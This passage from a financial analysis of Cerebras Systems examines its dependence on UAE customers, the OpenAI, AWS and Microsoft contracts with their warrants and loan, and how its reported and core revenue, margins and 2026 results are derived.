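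G42 was still the larger customer in early 2025. Over the last nine months of the year, its share of revenue was about 14%, while MBZUAI's was about 71%. Their combined share hardly changed, from 88% in the first quarter to about 86% in the rest of the year.

The Herfindahl index, a standard measure of concentration, adds up the squares of customers' percentage shares of revenue, so a company with a single customer scores 10,000. Leaving out the small customers, Cerebras scored 7,225 in 2024. Its 2025 score is 4,420 if G42 and MBZUAI count as separate customers, a large improvement, but 7,396 if they count as one, slightly worse than the year before.

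Counting G42 and MBZUAI as one customer is better for judging risk. If two unrelated customers each have a 10% chance of leaving in a given year, the chance that both leave is 1%. If one decision determines whether both leave, the chance is 10%. G42 and MBZUAI probably fall between these cases, since they have different needs but depend on the same government and US export rules.

Sales to customers outside the UAE grew from at most $44 million in 2024 to about $71 million in 2025, an increase of at least 64%. But these customers accounted for 14% of revenue in 2025, compared with at most 15% in 2024, so Cerebras was not noticeably less dependent on its two customers in the UAE.

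Sacra's *OpenAI's side chip* nevertheless says that deals with MBZUAI, OpenAI and Amazon "offset" the dependence on G42. It also gives MBZUAI's share of 2025 revenue as 78%, but that figure is probably the university's share of unpaid invoices.

### Advance payments and unpaid invoices

At the end of 2025, MBZUAI owed about $39 million of Cerebras's $50.4 million in unpaid customer invoices, or 77.9%. The amount was small, equal to roughly six weeks of MBZUAI's purchases that year. At the end of 2024, G42 had owed 91% of the unpaid total.

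Unpaid invoices were small partly because customers paid for much of their equipment in advance. At the end of 2024, Cerebras held about $640 million in customer deposits, more than twice its revenue for the year. Cerebras does not name the payers in its accounts, but G42 probably paid most of this money, since no other customer was buying on that scale. By the end of March 2026, the deposits had fallen to $368 million.

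These payments reduced the risk that Cerebras would build expensive machines and not be paid for them. They also helped finance the company, which in 2023 lost $127 million and sold at most $13 million of products and services to customers other than G42. The greater danger was that the orders would stop. A default by MBZUAI at the end of 2025 would have cost Cerebras about $39 million, while losing its business would have removed more than $300 million of annual revenue.

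### The share purchase and the security review

The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of federal agencies, reviewed G42's planned $335 million investment for national security risks. It can demand changes to an investment or advise the president to block it.

According to the industry news site 7wData, the committee looked at G42's past ties to Huawei, the Chinese technology company. The US government restricts sales of advanced chips to China and has treated Huawei as a security threat for years. An investor with links to both Cerebras and Huawei could in principle give a Chinese company access to American chip designs.

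CFIUS can review any deal that gives a foreign buyer control of a US company. If the company has sensitive technology, the committee can also review a smaller stake that comes with a board seat, access to private technical information or a say in important decisions. Cerebras and G42 changed their plan to give G42 non-voting shares. This weakened the case for a review but did not affect G42's influence as the customer providing 85% of Cerebras's revenue.

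The review made the IPO difficult because new investors could not know whether Cerebras would receive the $335 million or what conditions the government might impose. G42 was also the company's main customer, so a forced break could have cost Cerebras most of its sales. CFIUS was reviewing G42's investment, and its powers do not extend to ordinary sales, so 7wData is only partly right that customer concentration "nearly derailed" the first offering.

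The committee's clearance in March 2025 came halfway between the first public filing and its withdrawal, so the review accounts for only the first half of the delay.

G42 apparently never bought the shares it had planned to buy. Cerebras's published share counts show no non-voting shares at the end of 2025, and its preferred shares, the kind sold to private investors, increased that year only by the number sold in the Series G round. The agreement with G42 ended during 2025, producing an accounting gain that turned Cerebras's loss for the year into a profit.

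### Shares for one cent

G42 then obtained shares through warrants, which give their holder the right to buy shares at a fixed price. Cerebras gave it one warrant in December 2025 and another in April 2026, both with a fixed price of one cent a share. G42 used each in full within about a month.

| | First warrant | Second warrant | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-voting shares | 1,857,516 | 1,655,975 | 3,513,491 |
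| Amount G42 paid | $18,575 | $16,560 | $35,135 |
| Value in Cerebras's accounts | $152.4 million | $149.4 million | $301.8 million |
| Value at the $185 offer price | $343.6 million | $306.4 million | $650.0 million |

Cerebras valued the shares under the second warrant at $90.23 each, less than half the price in its IPO a month later. At the end of November 2026, at a market price of roughly $100, the shares from both warrants were worth about $350 million.

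G42 did not have to meet a purchase target before using either warrant. Cerebras still treats the warrants as a customer discount and will subtract their $301.8 million value from reported revenue as it records the related sales, which could take until October 2031. That schedule implies Cerebras expects G42 to remain a customer for years. The discount is about two and a half times the revenue Cerebras received from G42 in 2025.

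### Export licenses

US export rules affect Cerebras's business with the UAE more directly than CFIUS does, because they apply to the machines themselves. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security decides which advanced chips companies may export. In October 2023 it extended its license requirements to a group of countries that includes the UAE. In its draft prospectus of August 2024, Cerebras warned that getting a license takes a long time, and that the bureau could refuse one or attach conditions that Cerebras or its customer could not accept.

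By then Cerebras had the US government license it needed to ship its older CS-2 computers to G42 in the UAE. But G42 had placed all its machines in the United States, or planned to. Those machines needed no export license, because the rules allowed a company in Abu Dhabi to own a supercomputer in California and use it over the internet.

To address this route, the bureau proposed in January 2024 that American cloud providers check the identity of foreign customers and report some of those who train large AI models. Cerebras told investors that export rules had not yet hurt its business in the UAE, but that new ones could limit what it sold there.

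Cerebras's sales by region understate its dependence on the UAE, because G42's machines were in the United States and the company assigns revenue to the place where it bills the customer. For the first quarter of 2025, Cerebras reported $74.9 million from the United States and $24.6 million from Europe, the Middle East and Africa. Its two UAE customers accounted for about $87.6 million of revenue in that quarter, so it must have billed at least $63 million of that in the United States.

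A year later, revenue from Europe, the Middle East and Africa had risen to $123.2 million, close to the roughly $122 million from MBZUAI alone, so Cerebras seems to bill the university mainly outside the United States. Billing addresses do not show where the computers are, but changes in the licensing rules could affect any that go to the UAE, unlike the machines G42 had in the United States.

### How fragile was the revenue?

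Cerebras's growth in 2025 depended almost entirely on the UAE. If G42 and MBZUAI had bought half as much that year, total revenue would have been about $291 million, almost the same as in 2024. Supercomputer orders are large and irregular, so a customer can cut its spending sharply just by waiting for the next generation of machines.

A dominant customer can also demand better terms. According to Sacra's *Cerebras Margins Compressed by G42 Discount*, discounted hardware sales to G42 reduced Cerebras's gross margin in the first half of 2024. Sacra considers this common among makers of very large systems, which give their first big customer a discount in return for predictable orders and proof that the product works. That proof is weaker when the customer is also a business partner and a prospective shareholder, because it may have reasons to buy other than the quality of the machines.

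The main reply to these worries was that new contracts, especially OpenAI's, would soon make the UAE a much smaller part of the business. This was reasonable in May 2026, but those contracts had produced little revenue by then. Three weeks before the IPO, the chip research firm TechInsights wrote in *Cerebras S-1, Episode Two* (2026) that customer concentration and geopolitics "remain unaddressed". That was a fair description of the revenue Cerebras had reported for 2025, though too harsh on its efforts to find customers.

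Cerebras's results for the first quarter of 2026, published in June, were the first clear sign of change. The two UAE customers' combined share of revenue fell to 74%, from 88% a year earlier, even though their spending rose by more than 60%. Revenue from all other customers more than quadrupled, from about $12 million to $50 million. OpenAI accounted for $16.9 million of the $50 million, but even without it, revenue from the other customers almost tripled. MBZUAI's share of unpaid invoices also fell, from 78% to 41%, while an unnamed third customer owed 32%.

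Cerebras's dependence on the UAE probably continued to shrink during the year. In the third quarter, hardware revenue fell to $68.9 million from $96.8 million a year earlier, while revenue from cloud and other services grew by 265% to $141.9 million, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Cerebras Systems CBRS Q3 2026* (2026). Hardware, which had mostly gone to the UAE, fell from 71% of revenue to a third.

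The UAE's share in that quarter was roughly half, assuming that G42 and MBZUAI bought all the hardware and about $32 million of services, the least they could have bought in the first quarter. The true share would be lower if other customers bought some of the hardware, and higher if G42 and MBZUAI spent more on cloud computing.

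## The contracts with OpenAI, Amazon and Microsoft

Cerebras's best prospect of depending less on the UAE was an agreement it signed with OpenAI in December 2025. In its prospectus, Cerebras said the agreement made up a substantial part of its projected revenue for the next several years. OpenAI has also lent Cerebras about $1.0 billion and can earn up to 33.4 million Cerebras shares at almost no cost.

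### An order for 750 megawatts

OpenAI agreed to take 750 megawatts of computing capacity in stages from 2026 through 2028, with an option on another 1,250 megawatts by 2030. The industry measures such orders in electrical power because the power supply limits how many machines a data center can run. The 750 megawatts would run about 30,000 CS-3s at 25 kilowatts each, if none of the power went to cooling. Cerebras hosts the machines, and OpenAI pays to use them. OpenAI already runs a fast coding product, Codex-Spark, on Cerebras systems, and the two companies have agreed to design future models and hardware together.

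OpenAI and Cerebras disclosed no price when they announced their deal on 14 January 2026. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Signs $10 Billion Deal With Cerebras for AI Computing* (2026) cited people familiar with the matter who said it was worth more than $10 billion, but Cerebras's prospectus later gave the value as more than $20 billion. Both figures are for 750 megawatts, so the price per megawatt doubled, from at least $13.3 million to at least $26.7 million.

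"More than $10 billion" is true of a $20 billion contract, but someone who knew the full value probably wouldn't have described it that way. Bloomberg's sources may have counted only part of what OpenAI would pay, or the companies may have changed the terms later. The $20 billion figure is the better one to use, because Cerebras is legally liable for what it tells investors in a prospectus. That figure excludes the option, which would add about $33 billion at the same price per megawatt.

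### The loan

OpenAI's loan helps Cerebras pay for machines and data center space before the computing revenue arrives. Cerebras received $1,004.6 million, according to its first-quarter report, *Form 10-Q* (2026). The interest rate is 6% a year, or about $60 million on the full amount. Cerebras must repay the loan in equal installments over three years, starting after it delivers the last part of the first 250 megawatts, and must finish by the end of 2032. It can repay in computing instead of cash, in which case OpenAI waives the interest.

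By the end of March, Cerebras had begun repaying OpenAI's loan with computing. It had deducted $21.6 million of OpenAI's bills from the debt. This was more than the $16.9 million of revenue it recorded from OpenAI in the quarter, so OpenAI seems to have paid for its first computing with money it had already lent.

Cerebras listed $621.3 million of the remaining $982.9 million debt as due within a year. Equal installments over three years would repay only about a third each year, so the company presumably expected to repay most of the debt in computing services by the spring of 2027.

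A loan repaid this way is much like the customer deposits that financed Cerebras's earlier machines. The main difference is that OpenAI can demand early repayment under some conditions.

### The warrant

OpenAI's warrant lets it buy up to 33,445,026 shares for $0.00001 each, or about $334 in total. The shares have no voting rights, but each converts into one ordinary Class A share. OpenAI has to earn the right to buy them, a process known as vesting, and the conditions differ for each of three blocks of shares. The value columns use the offer price and the approximate market price at the end of November 2026.

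| What OpenAI must do, or what must happen | Shares | Value at $185 | Value at $100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI makes the loan | 4.46 million | $0.83 billion | $0.45 billion |
| Cerebras's market value averages more than $40 billion over 30 days, or OpenAI pays certain fees | 5.57 million | $1.03 billion | $0.56 billion |
| Cerebras delivers capacity, up to 2 gigawatts | 23.41 million | $4.33 billion | $2.34 billion |
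| Total | 33.45 million | $6.19 billion | $3.34 billion |

At the offer price, the shares for making the loan were worth more than four-fifths of the $1.0 billion OpenAI had lent, on top of any interest. Cerebras recorded $365.8 million of new customer warrants in the first quarter, almost certainly for this block, or about $82 a share. Even at that value, the shares would be far too much to pay for the loan. They make more sense as a discount on the computing that OpenAI had agreed to buy.

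Market value is the share price multiplied by the number of shares, and Cerebras had about 226.5 million shares outstanding in June. The share price that meets the $40 billion test is therefore:

$40 billion ÷ 226.5 million = about $177

The $185 offer price was just above that level, and the first day's close of $311.07 was far above it. By late November the shares had fallen well below it, but OpenAI would normally keep any shares that had already vested.

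OpenAI earns all 23.41 million delivery shares only if it takes 2 gigawatts of capacity, which is the original 750 megawatts plus the entire option. If these shares vest evenly with capacity, the original order would earn OpenAI about 8.8 million of them. With the two smaller blocks, it would have 18.8 million shares, worth $3.5 billion at the offer price, which is equivalent to a discount of about 17% on a $20 billion order. At $100 a share, the discount would be about 9%.

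The value of OpenAI's discount therefore depends on Cerebras's share price, which depends heavily on OpenAI. If the contract pushes the share price up, OpenAI's computing gets cheaper. Giving the discount in shares saves Cerebras cash and gives its largest future customer a reason to keep ordering. The other shareholders bear the cost through dilution. OpenAI made a similar arrangement with AMD in October 2025, for up to 160 million AMD shares.

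### Is the deal circular?

In circular financing, a supplier gives a customer money that the customer spends on the supplier's products. For example, if a chipmaker invests $100 million in a start-up that spends it all on the chipmaker's chips, the chipmaker reports $100 million of sales, but no money has come in from outside. If investors take those sales as evidence of demand, the chipmaker's share price may rise, and the company can raise more money to invest in more customers.

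In ordinary vendor finance, the supplier also provides the money. It lends a customer the price of a machine, and the customer repays the loan from what it earns with the machine. The sale is sound if the customer has a real use for the machine and can repay. It starts to look circular if the customer can repay only by borrowing more from the supplier. A customer discount is simpler. If a buyer gets $20 off a $100 product, the seller should report $80 of revenue.

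The agreement between Cerebras and OpenAI has elements of all three, but unlike in vendor finance, the customer, OpenAI, is lending to the supplier, Cerebras.

| What changes hands | From | To | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loan | OpenAI | Cerebras | $1,004.6 million |
| Shares earned by making the loan | Cerebras | OpenAI | 4.46 million |
| Computing charged against the loan | Cerebras | OpenAI | $21.6 million by the end of March 2026 |
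| Payment for the rest of the computing | OpenAI | Cerebras | Most of the $20 billion or more |
| Further shares | Cerebras | OpenAI | Up to 29.0 million |

Cerebras also pays its suppliers for chips, equipment and data center space. It spent $132.0 million on property and equipment for all its customers in the first quarter.

The main argument for calling the deal circular is that OpenAI could sell its Cerebras shares and spend the proceeds on Cerebras computing. At the offer price of $185, the 4.46 million shares it earned by making the loan would raise about $825 million, enough to pay for roughly 31 of the 750 megawatts. Cerebras would then report revenue that its own shareholders had in effect paid for. The contract also helped Cerebras sell its shares at that price, which raised the value of OpenAI's warrant. And the first computing that OpenAI bought brought Cerebras no new cash, because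 the companies deducted the bill from the loan.

OpenAI supplied the cash for the loan, however, and Cerebras has to repay it in money or computing. OpenAI also has a use for the computing, since it has hundreds of millions of users who want quick answers. Cerebras has to build and run the machines before it earns the revenue, so it can't produce the revenue just by moving money around. It also has to subtract the warrant's value from its reported revenue, as it does with G42's warrant.

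The agreement looks more like a large advance order with a discount paid in shares than like circular financing. Even at $185 a share, the discount would cover only about a sixth of the original order, and OpenAI would have to find the rest of the money elsewhere. Whether it can matters more to Cerebras than whether the deal is called circular. OpenAI depends heavily on outside investors to fund its growth, and if they became less willing to invest, Cerebras could lose orders while its share price fell.

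### If Cerebras delivers late

Cerebras must deliver the capacity in stages, each with a minimum size and a deadline, across a specified number of data centers. If it misses the deadlines or its service falls too far below the agreed standard, OpenAI can cancel part or all of the agreement.

Cerebras may have to repay the loan balance immediately, with interest, if the agreement ends for any reason except an uncorrected serious breach by OpenAI, or if certain other events occur. OpenAI can also tell the bank holding the loan money to stop taking instructions from Cerebras. This gives OpenAI some protection, because much of the money was probably still in the bank in the spring. Cerebras's restricted cash, which it can't spend freely, rose by $800.4 million in the quarter it received the loan.

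Before the IPO, Cerebras would have had serious trouble repaying the loan early. At the end of 2025 it had $701.7 million in unrestricted cash, less than the loan. After the IPO it could easily have repaid it all. Losing the contract would do far more damage, because Cerebras would have bought machines and leased buildings for a customer that no longer wanted them.

OpenAI might not cancel over a short delay if it still needed the computing. Its right to cancel would matter most if it wanted to spend less, because a missed date would then let it leave the contract or negotiate a lower price from a strong position. Investors were considering that possibility at the end of the year. On 5 December, Prior (2026) argued in *OpenAI Spending Worries Overshadow Cerebras* that OpenAI was affecting Cerebras's share price more than any technology partnership announced that month. That is debatable,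 since the shares had risen 17% four days earlier on the Nvidia partnership.

### Customers that Cerebras may not serve

The agreement also bars Cerebras from working with certain named competitors of OpenAI or selling them certain products and services. The prospectus doesn't identify them, but Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, is reportedly one.

Cerebras may have given up the ability to sell to Anthropic, one of the few other companies that could place an order of similar size. In its prospectus, Cerebras uses Anthropic's Claude Code, one of the leading AI coding products, to show how quickly demand for fast AI is growing, and cites reported sales at a rate of $2.5 billion a year in February 2026. Programmers might pay for speed because they have to wait for the AI to finish writing code.

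Cerebras acknowledges that such restrictions could limit its growth and make it harder to find a wider range of customers. It probably had to accept them to win OpenAI's business. For a company so dependent on two related customers, a contract worth more than $20 billion was hard to refuse, but it moves Cerebras towards depending on OpenAI instead.

### The $25 billion backlog

A company's reported remaining performance obligations, often called backlog, are the amount that customers have committed in signed contracts to pay for products and services not yet delivered. The figure normally excludes options, such as OpenAI's right to order another 1.25 gigawatts.

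In its second-quarter results, Cerebras reported remaining performance obligations of $25.4 billion, about 50 times its revenue for 2025. If OpenAI's contract contributed just over $20 billion, it made up about four-fifths of the total. The company also said it planned to more than triple its revenue in 2027.

Backlog is stronger evidence of future sales than a forecast because customers have signed contracts, but it is weaker than revenue because Cerebras has to deliver before it can collect most of the money. The total also includes orders that a customer could cancel if Cerebras delivered late. The backlog is concentrated in OpenAI's order, so halving that contract would remove about $10 billion, or 20 times Cerebras's 2025 sales.

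### Amazon's lease and warrant

Cerebras signed a term sheet, an outline of a contract, with Amazon Web Services (AWS) in March 2026. AWS agreed to become the first of the largest cloud companies to install Cerebras machines in its own data centers. The term sheet bound both companies to an initial multi-year lease and set the prices, the minimum capacity and some exclusive rights for AWS. At the time of the IPO, they still had to negotiate the full contract, and Cerebras warned that they might fail to agree. They had signed it by the first-quarter earnings call on 23 June, according to MarketBeat (2026).

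AWS also receives a warrant to buy up to 2,696,678 shares at $100 each. It earns that right mainly by purchasing far more equipment than the first lease covers.

| | OpenAI's warrant | AWS's warrant |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum number of shares | 33.4 million | 2.7 million |
| Price per share | $0.00001 | $100 |
| Cost of buying them all | $334 | $270 million |
| Gain if the shares trade at $185 | $6.19 billion | $229 million |
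| Gain if the shares trade at $100 | $3.34 billion | Nothing |

AWS's warrant is much closer to an ordinary incentive than OpenAI's. AWS profits only if it buys a lot of equipment and Cerebras shares trade above $100, so at the late November price the warrant would have given it no immediate gain. OpenAI pays almost nothing for its shares, so they have value at any market price, although they are worth less as the price falls.

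AWS also supplies the building and the power, so Cerebras can expand there without finding another data center. The deal lets it reach AWS's many business customers without winning each one separately. The value of the lease isn't public, but Cerebras says AWS could account for a material part of its revenue if purchases grow as planned.

### The Microsoft agreement

On 12 November 2026, Cerebras announced that Microsoft had become a customer. *Surging AI chip revenue and Microsoft deal boost Cerebras Systems stock* (Wheatley, 2026) reports that Cerebras gave few details. Feldman told analysts that the companies had signed the agreement about a month earlier and that revenue should begin in the first quarter of 2027. Cerebras had also recently signed a deal with Oracle, another large cloud company.

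The shares rose about 17% the next day, according to Reuters' *Cerebras shares surge as profit surprise, forecast raise ease AI spending worries* (2026). Cerebras had raised its sales forecast for the year in the same announcement, so it is hard to tell how much of the rise came from the Microsoft news.

Wheatley noted that the backlog had grown only from about $25 billion to $26 billion during the third quarter, which did little to settle concerns that the new deals were small. This is a fair point about the earlier deals. Cerebras recorded about $211 million of revenue in the quarter, so it must have added about $0.8 billion of new orders, though this estimate is rough because the backlog figure is rounded. However, the quarter ended on 30 September, and if Feldman's timing was right, Cerebras and Microsoft signed in October. Any effect of that deal on the backlog would appear in the next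 set of results.

The Microsoft agreement shows that AWS's exclusive rights don't completely stop Cerebras from selling to AWS's biggest rivals. But until Cerebras or Microsoft publishes the size of the order, the agreement is weak evidence that OpenAI's share of Cerebras's future revenue will fall.

### How much has Cerebras delivered?

Cerebras had delivered very little of OpenAI's $20 billion order by the spring. Its first-quarter revenue from OpenAI was $16.9 million, less than 0.1% of the contract. In the third quarter, its revenue from cloud and other services reached $141.9 million, which would be only 0.7% of the contract even if all of it had come from OpenAI.

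These figures also give a rough upper limit on the capacity in use. If OpenAI's payment of $26.7 million per megawatt covers three to five years of service, each megawatt would bring in $1.3 million to $2.2 million a quarter, and $141.9 million would pay for 64 to 106 megawatts. The true figure was probably lower, because Cerebras had other cloud customers, including those in the UAE. Machines that started work late in the quarter would add little to revenue, so the capacity installed by the end of September could have been somewhat higher. Still, Cerebras was probably well short of the first 250 megawatts.

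A shortage of data center space was one reason for slow progress. In June, Cerebras (2026) reported that its first-quarter core revenue, its own adjusted measure, had risen 92%. The shares still fell 10% because the shortage was reducing its profit margins, as Dina reported in *Cerebras stock falls as a building shortage bites* (2026). Management said on the earnings call that it was renting capacity from other companies to meet demand, and that this would temporarily lower the margin on its cloud business.

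To solve the problem, Cerebras has to make more chips, find buildings with enough power, install cooling that can supply cold water, and then connect and test the machines. The company says in its prospectus that it has limited experience in choosing, obtaining and running data centers. Its lease liabilities rose from $261.8 million to $378.7 million in the first three months of 2026 as it took on new leases.

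Cerebras had secured roughly 600 megawatts through 2027, less than the 750 OpenAI contracted for, but OpenAI's deliveries continue through 2028. If OpenAI takes 250 megawatts a year, it will need 500 by the end of 2027, which would leave about 100 for everyone else. Delays at a few buildings could use up that margin, and Cerebras would then have to give its other cloud customers less capacity or miss OpenAI's deadlines.

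Cerebras also has to pay for the machines to fill this space. Although the company had raised billions in the IPO, Feldman said in November that it was looking at further ways to finance its expansion.

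## Profit and loss in the accounts

Cerebras reported a net profit of $237.8 million for 2025 but an operating loss of $145.9 million. The operating loss is the amount by which the costs of serving customers, developing chips and running the company exceeded sales. Net profit also includes interest, tax, and gains or losses on financial contracts. One such contract, with G42, produced a gain of $363.3 million in 2025.

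### From an operating loss to a net profit

The table follows the accounts in Cerebras's prospectus from revenue to net profit, in millions of dollars.

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 290.3 | 510.0 |
| Cost of revenue | −167.5 | −310.9 |
| Operating expenses | −224.2 | −344.9 |
| **Operating loss** | **−101.4** | **−145.9** |
| Contract to sell shares to G42 | −401.3 | +363.3 |
| Interest and other items | +23.0 | +27.4 |
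| Income tax | −1.9 | −7.1 |
| **Net profit or loss** | **−481.6** | **+237.8** |

G42 had agreed to buy $335 million of Cerebras shares at a later date, an arrangement called a forward contract. If the shares rise in value before the sale, the company has promised to sell them for less than they are worth, and it records the difference as a liability. For example, if a company agrees to sell a share for $15 and the share is later worth $25, the company records a $10 liability and a $10 loss. If the two sides then cancel the deal, the liability disappears and the company records a $10 gain, although neither side has paid anything.

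Cerebras recorded a $401.3 million loss on the G42 contract in 2024 and a $363.3 million gain in the second quarter of 2025, when the obligation ended. The gain reversed most of the previous year's loss. Without the contract, Cerebras would have lost $80.3 million in 2024 and $125.5 million in 2025.

The size of the gain is plausible. If G42's price was the same $14.66 a share that other investors paid in 2024, $335 million would have bought about 22.9 million shares. A liability of $363.3 million would then imply a value of about $30.50 a share, which is below the $36.23 that private investors paid in September 2025.

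Cancelling the contract benefited existing shareholders because Cerebras no longer had to issue those shares at an old, low price. But the company also gave up $335 million in cash, and G42 later received warrants to buy shares cheaply, which Cerebras valued at $301.8 million. The 2025 profit includes the whole benefit of cancelling the contract but almost none of the cost of the warrants.

### The adjusted loss and the profit for common shareholders

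In its prospectus, Cerebras also gives an adjusted net loss of $75.7 million for 2025. This figure leaves out the forward-contract gain and the $49.8 million cost of paying employees in shares:

$237.8 million − $363.3 million + $49.8 million = −$75.7 million

The adjusted loss more than tripled from $21.8 million in 2024, while the net result improved by $719 million. The adjusted figures show the trend better, since the operating loss also grew. But they understate the size of the loss by excluding employees' pay in shares, the cost of which falls on other shareholders through dilution. The $125.5 million loss is therefore a fairer measure of the year.

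A fourth figure, $87.9 million, is the part of the net profit attributable to common shareholders. Before the IPO, private investors held preferred shares, which entitled them to part of any profit. To calculate earnings per share, Cerebras had to divide the year's profit between the preferred and common shares, roughly in proportion to the number of each. It assigned $150.0 million to the preferred shares and $87.9 million to the common shares, or $1.64 per common share. Cerebras did not pay out either amount.

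The preferred shares became common shares at the IPO, so the $1.64 figure was of little use to anyone buying in May 2026. Cerebras also calculated 2025 earnings as if those shares had already converted and it had recorded a $150.5 million charge for stock awards that the IPO would trigger. The result was $0.48 a share, which still included the G42 gain.

### Why gross margin was likely to fall

Gross margin is the share of revenue left after the direct cost of what a company sells:

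gross margin = (revenue − cost of revenue) ÷ revenue

Cerebras's gross margin was 12% in 2022, 33% in 2023, 42% in 2024 and 39% in 2025. The fall in 2025 came entirely from the cloud business.

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | 35% | 43% |
| Cloud and other services | 61% | 30% |
| Whole company | 42% | 39% |

Cerebras warned investors before the IPO that its gross margin would probably fall further, partly because of the cost of data centers. That cost includes depreciation, which spreads the price of the machines over the years the company uses them. In the first half of 2026, depreciation and amortization rose to $42.6 million from $9.3 million a year earlier.

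Pass-through charges also lower the average margin, though they don't reduce profit. Cerebras pays some data center costs on behalf of particular customers and bills them for little more than it paid. In the second quarter of 2026, it recorded $14.5 million of this revenue against $14.1 million of costs, a margin of about 3%.

The third reason was the customer warrants, whose value Cerebras subtracts from revenue. This deduction, called contra-revenue, lowers the gross margin because it reduces revenue but not costs.

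### Contra-revenue and core revenue

Suppose Cerebras bills a customer $1,000 for computing that costs $600 to provide. It also bills $100 for data center work that costs $97. The customer pays the full $1,100 in cash but also receives shares worth $150 for its order.

| | Under accounting rules | Core measure |
|---|---|---|
| Computing | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Pass-through charge | $100 | Left out |
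| Value of the shares | −$150 | Left out |
| **Revenue** | **$950** | **$1,000** |
| Costs | $697 | $600 |
| **Gross profit** | **$253** | **$400** |
| **Gross margin** | **27%** | **40%** |

The last column follows the method that Cerebras has used since listing for what it calls core revenue:

core revenue = reported revenue − pass-through revenue + contra-revenue from warrants

Cerebras reported revenue of $180.1 million for the second quarter of 2026. To calculate core revenue, it subtracted $14.5 million of pass-through revenue and added back $44.3 million for warrants, for a total of $209.9 million. Its core profit figures also exclude stock awards.

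Removing pass-through revenue is reasonable, because that revenue depends on how fast customers fit out their data centers and earns Cerebras almost no profit. Adding back the warrants is harder to defend. Cerebras argues that their cost involves no cash, varies with the timing of customers' orders and does not reflect its prices. But customers presumably consider the shares when they decide what to pay. If Cerebras had offered the same discount in cash, core revenue would have been lower.

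The choice of measure matters most for hardware. In the second quarter, warrants reduced hardware revenue by about a third, from $82.1 million to $54.1 million. The hardware business had a gross margin of 39% on the core measure but 2% under accounting rules.

This gap is likely to last. At the end of June, Cerebras had $1.13 billion of customer warrants on its balance sheet that it had yet to subtract from revenue, up from $152 million six months earlier.

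### Results since the listing

Cerebras has published three sets of quarterly results since the IPO, although the first covers a period before it. Dollar amounts in the table are in millions, except the loss per share.

| 2026 | First quarter | Second quarter | Third quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported revenue | 193.4 | 180.1 | 210.8 |
| Hardware | 110.6 | 54.1 | 68.9 |
| Cloud and other services | 82.8 | 126.0 | 141.9 |
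| Core revenue | 191.3 | 209.9 | 230.9 |
| Reported gross margin | 45% | 14% | 20% |
| Net loss | 14.0 | 450.5 | about 160 (estimate) |
| Loss per share | $0.22 | $2.98 | $0.67 |
| Core net profit or loss | −2.5 | −6.9 | +29.8 |

Core revenue rose each quarter, but reported revenue fell in the second quarter because warrant deductions grew from $2.1 million to $44.3 million. Cloud revenue grew on both measures. Cerebras' *news releases* (2026) report third-quarter core cloud revenue of $144.9 million, up 272% from a year earlier.

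The second-quarter loss came mostly from employees' stock awards. Some awards depended on a listing, so Cerebras recorded no expense for them until the IPO, when it had to record the share that employees had already earned through past work. Stock-award expense for the quarter was $377.0 million, and the awards released by the IPO added $22.8 million in payroll tax. Together these equaled 84% of the quarter's operating loss of $477.2 million.

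The second-quarter expense was much larger than the $150.5 million estimate in the prospectus, which covered only awards for which employees had met the work requirement by the end of 2025. The expense also covered work done in 2026 and newer awards.

Stock awards remained a large expense after the IPO. They cost $155.1 million in the third quarter, according to 24/7 Wall St., more than three times the total for 2025. Cerebras calls this a non-cash expense, which is true of the shares, but it paid cash for employees' taxes at the IPO.

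Cerebras's operations used $47.5 million in cash in the first half of 2026, much less than its net loss of $464.5 million. Those figures exclude purchases of machines and other equipment, which used far more cash than operations did.

### A miss and a beat in the third quarter

On 12 November, 24/7 Wall St. reported that Cerebras's third-quarter revenue had missed analysts' expectations by 1.8%, while Wheatley wrote that it had comfortably beaten them. Both used the same forecast of about $214.7 million. Reported revenue was below the forecast at $210.8 million, while core revenue was 7.5% above it at $230.9 million.

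Analysts were almost certainly forecasting core revenue, so sales beat their forecasts. In August Cerebras had told them to expect core revenue of $214 million to $216 million, and it had given no forecast for reported revenue.

The loss of $0.67 a share also looked much worse than the $0.14 analysts had expected, but their forecast must have left out stock awards. A loss of $0.14 a share would come to only about $30 million, far less than the quarter's stock awards alone. Wheatley describes the $0.67 as a loss before stock awards, which can't be right. Subtracting the stock awards and $36.4 million for warrants from the core profit gives a net loss of about $160 million, which fits $0.67 a share.

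Cerebras made a core profit of $29.8 million, according to *发布利好，英伟达竞争对手，盘后暴涨超18%* (2026) in 证券时报 (Securities Times). Wheatley gives an adjusted operating margin of −14%, which implies that Cerebras made a core operating loss of about $32 million from selling computers and computing time. The company must therefore have had about $62 million of other income, most of it probably interest on the money raised in the IPO.

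The reported gross margin was 20%, below the 35.7% analysts had expected, according to the business news service 第一财经 (Yicai) in *Cerebras Systems第三财季核心营收为2.309亿美元 高于预估* (2026). Part of this gap comes from how Cerebras accounts for warrants. Adding them back and removing pass-through revenue raises the margin to roughly 34%, and leaving out stock awards would raise it further.

### Forecasts for 2026 and 2027

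Cerebras has beaten its own forecasts by a wide margin in both quarters for which it has given them.

| 2026 | Core revenue forecast | Actual | Core operating margin forecast | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second quarter | about $194 million | $209.9 million | −32% to −30% | −16% |
| Third quarter | $214–216 million | $230.9 million | −25% to −23% | −14% |
| Fourth quarter | $310–330 million | Not yet known | Near break-even | Not yet known |

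The second-quarter forecast appears to have been very cautious. Cerebras published it on 23 June, a week before the quarter ended, and core revenue was still 8% above the forecast. A newly listed company has good reason to set targets it can beat, so these results are better evidence of growth than of management's ability to forecast it.

In June, Cerebras forecast 2026 core revenue of $855–865 million. It raised the forecast to $880–890 million in August and to $940–960 million in November. The middle of the latest range is about 86% above 2025 revenue. To reach that range, core revenue would have to grow 34% to 43% from the third quarter to the fourth. Analysts had expected $271.2 million for the fourth quarter.

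If Cerebras also triples its revenue in 2027, as it plans, core revenue would reach about $2.85 billion. Reported revenue could be noticeably lower because of the warrants.

### Weaknesses in financial controls

Cerebras also disclosed in its prospectus that it had material weaknesses in its financial controls, the checks a company uses to keep its accounts accurate. A material weakness is a flaw that could let a significant error into the accounts without anyone finding it in time. It does not mean the published figures are wrong, and outside accountants had audited the figures for 2024 and 2025.

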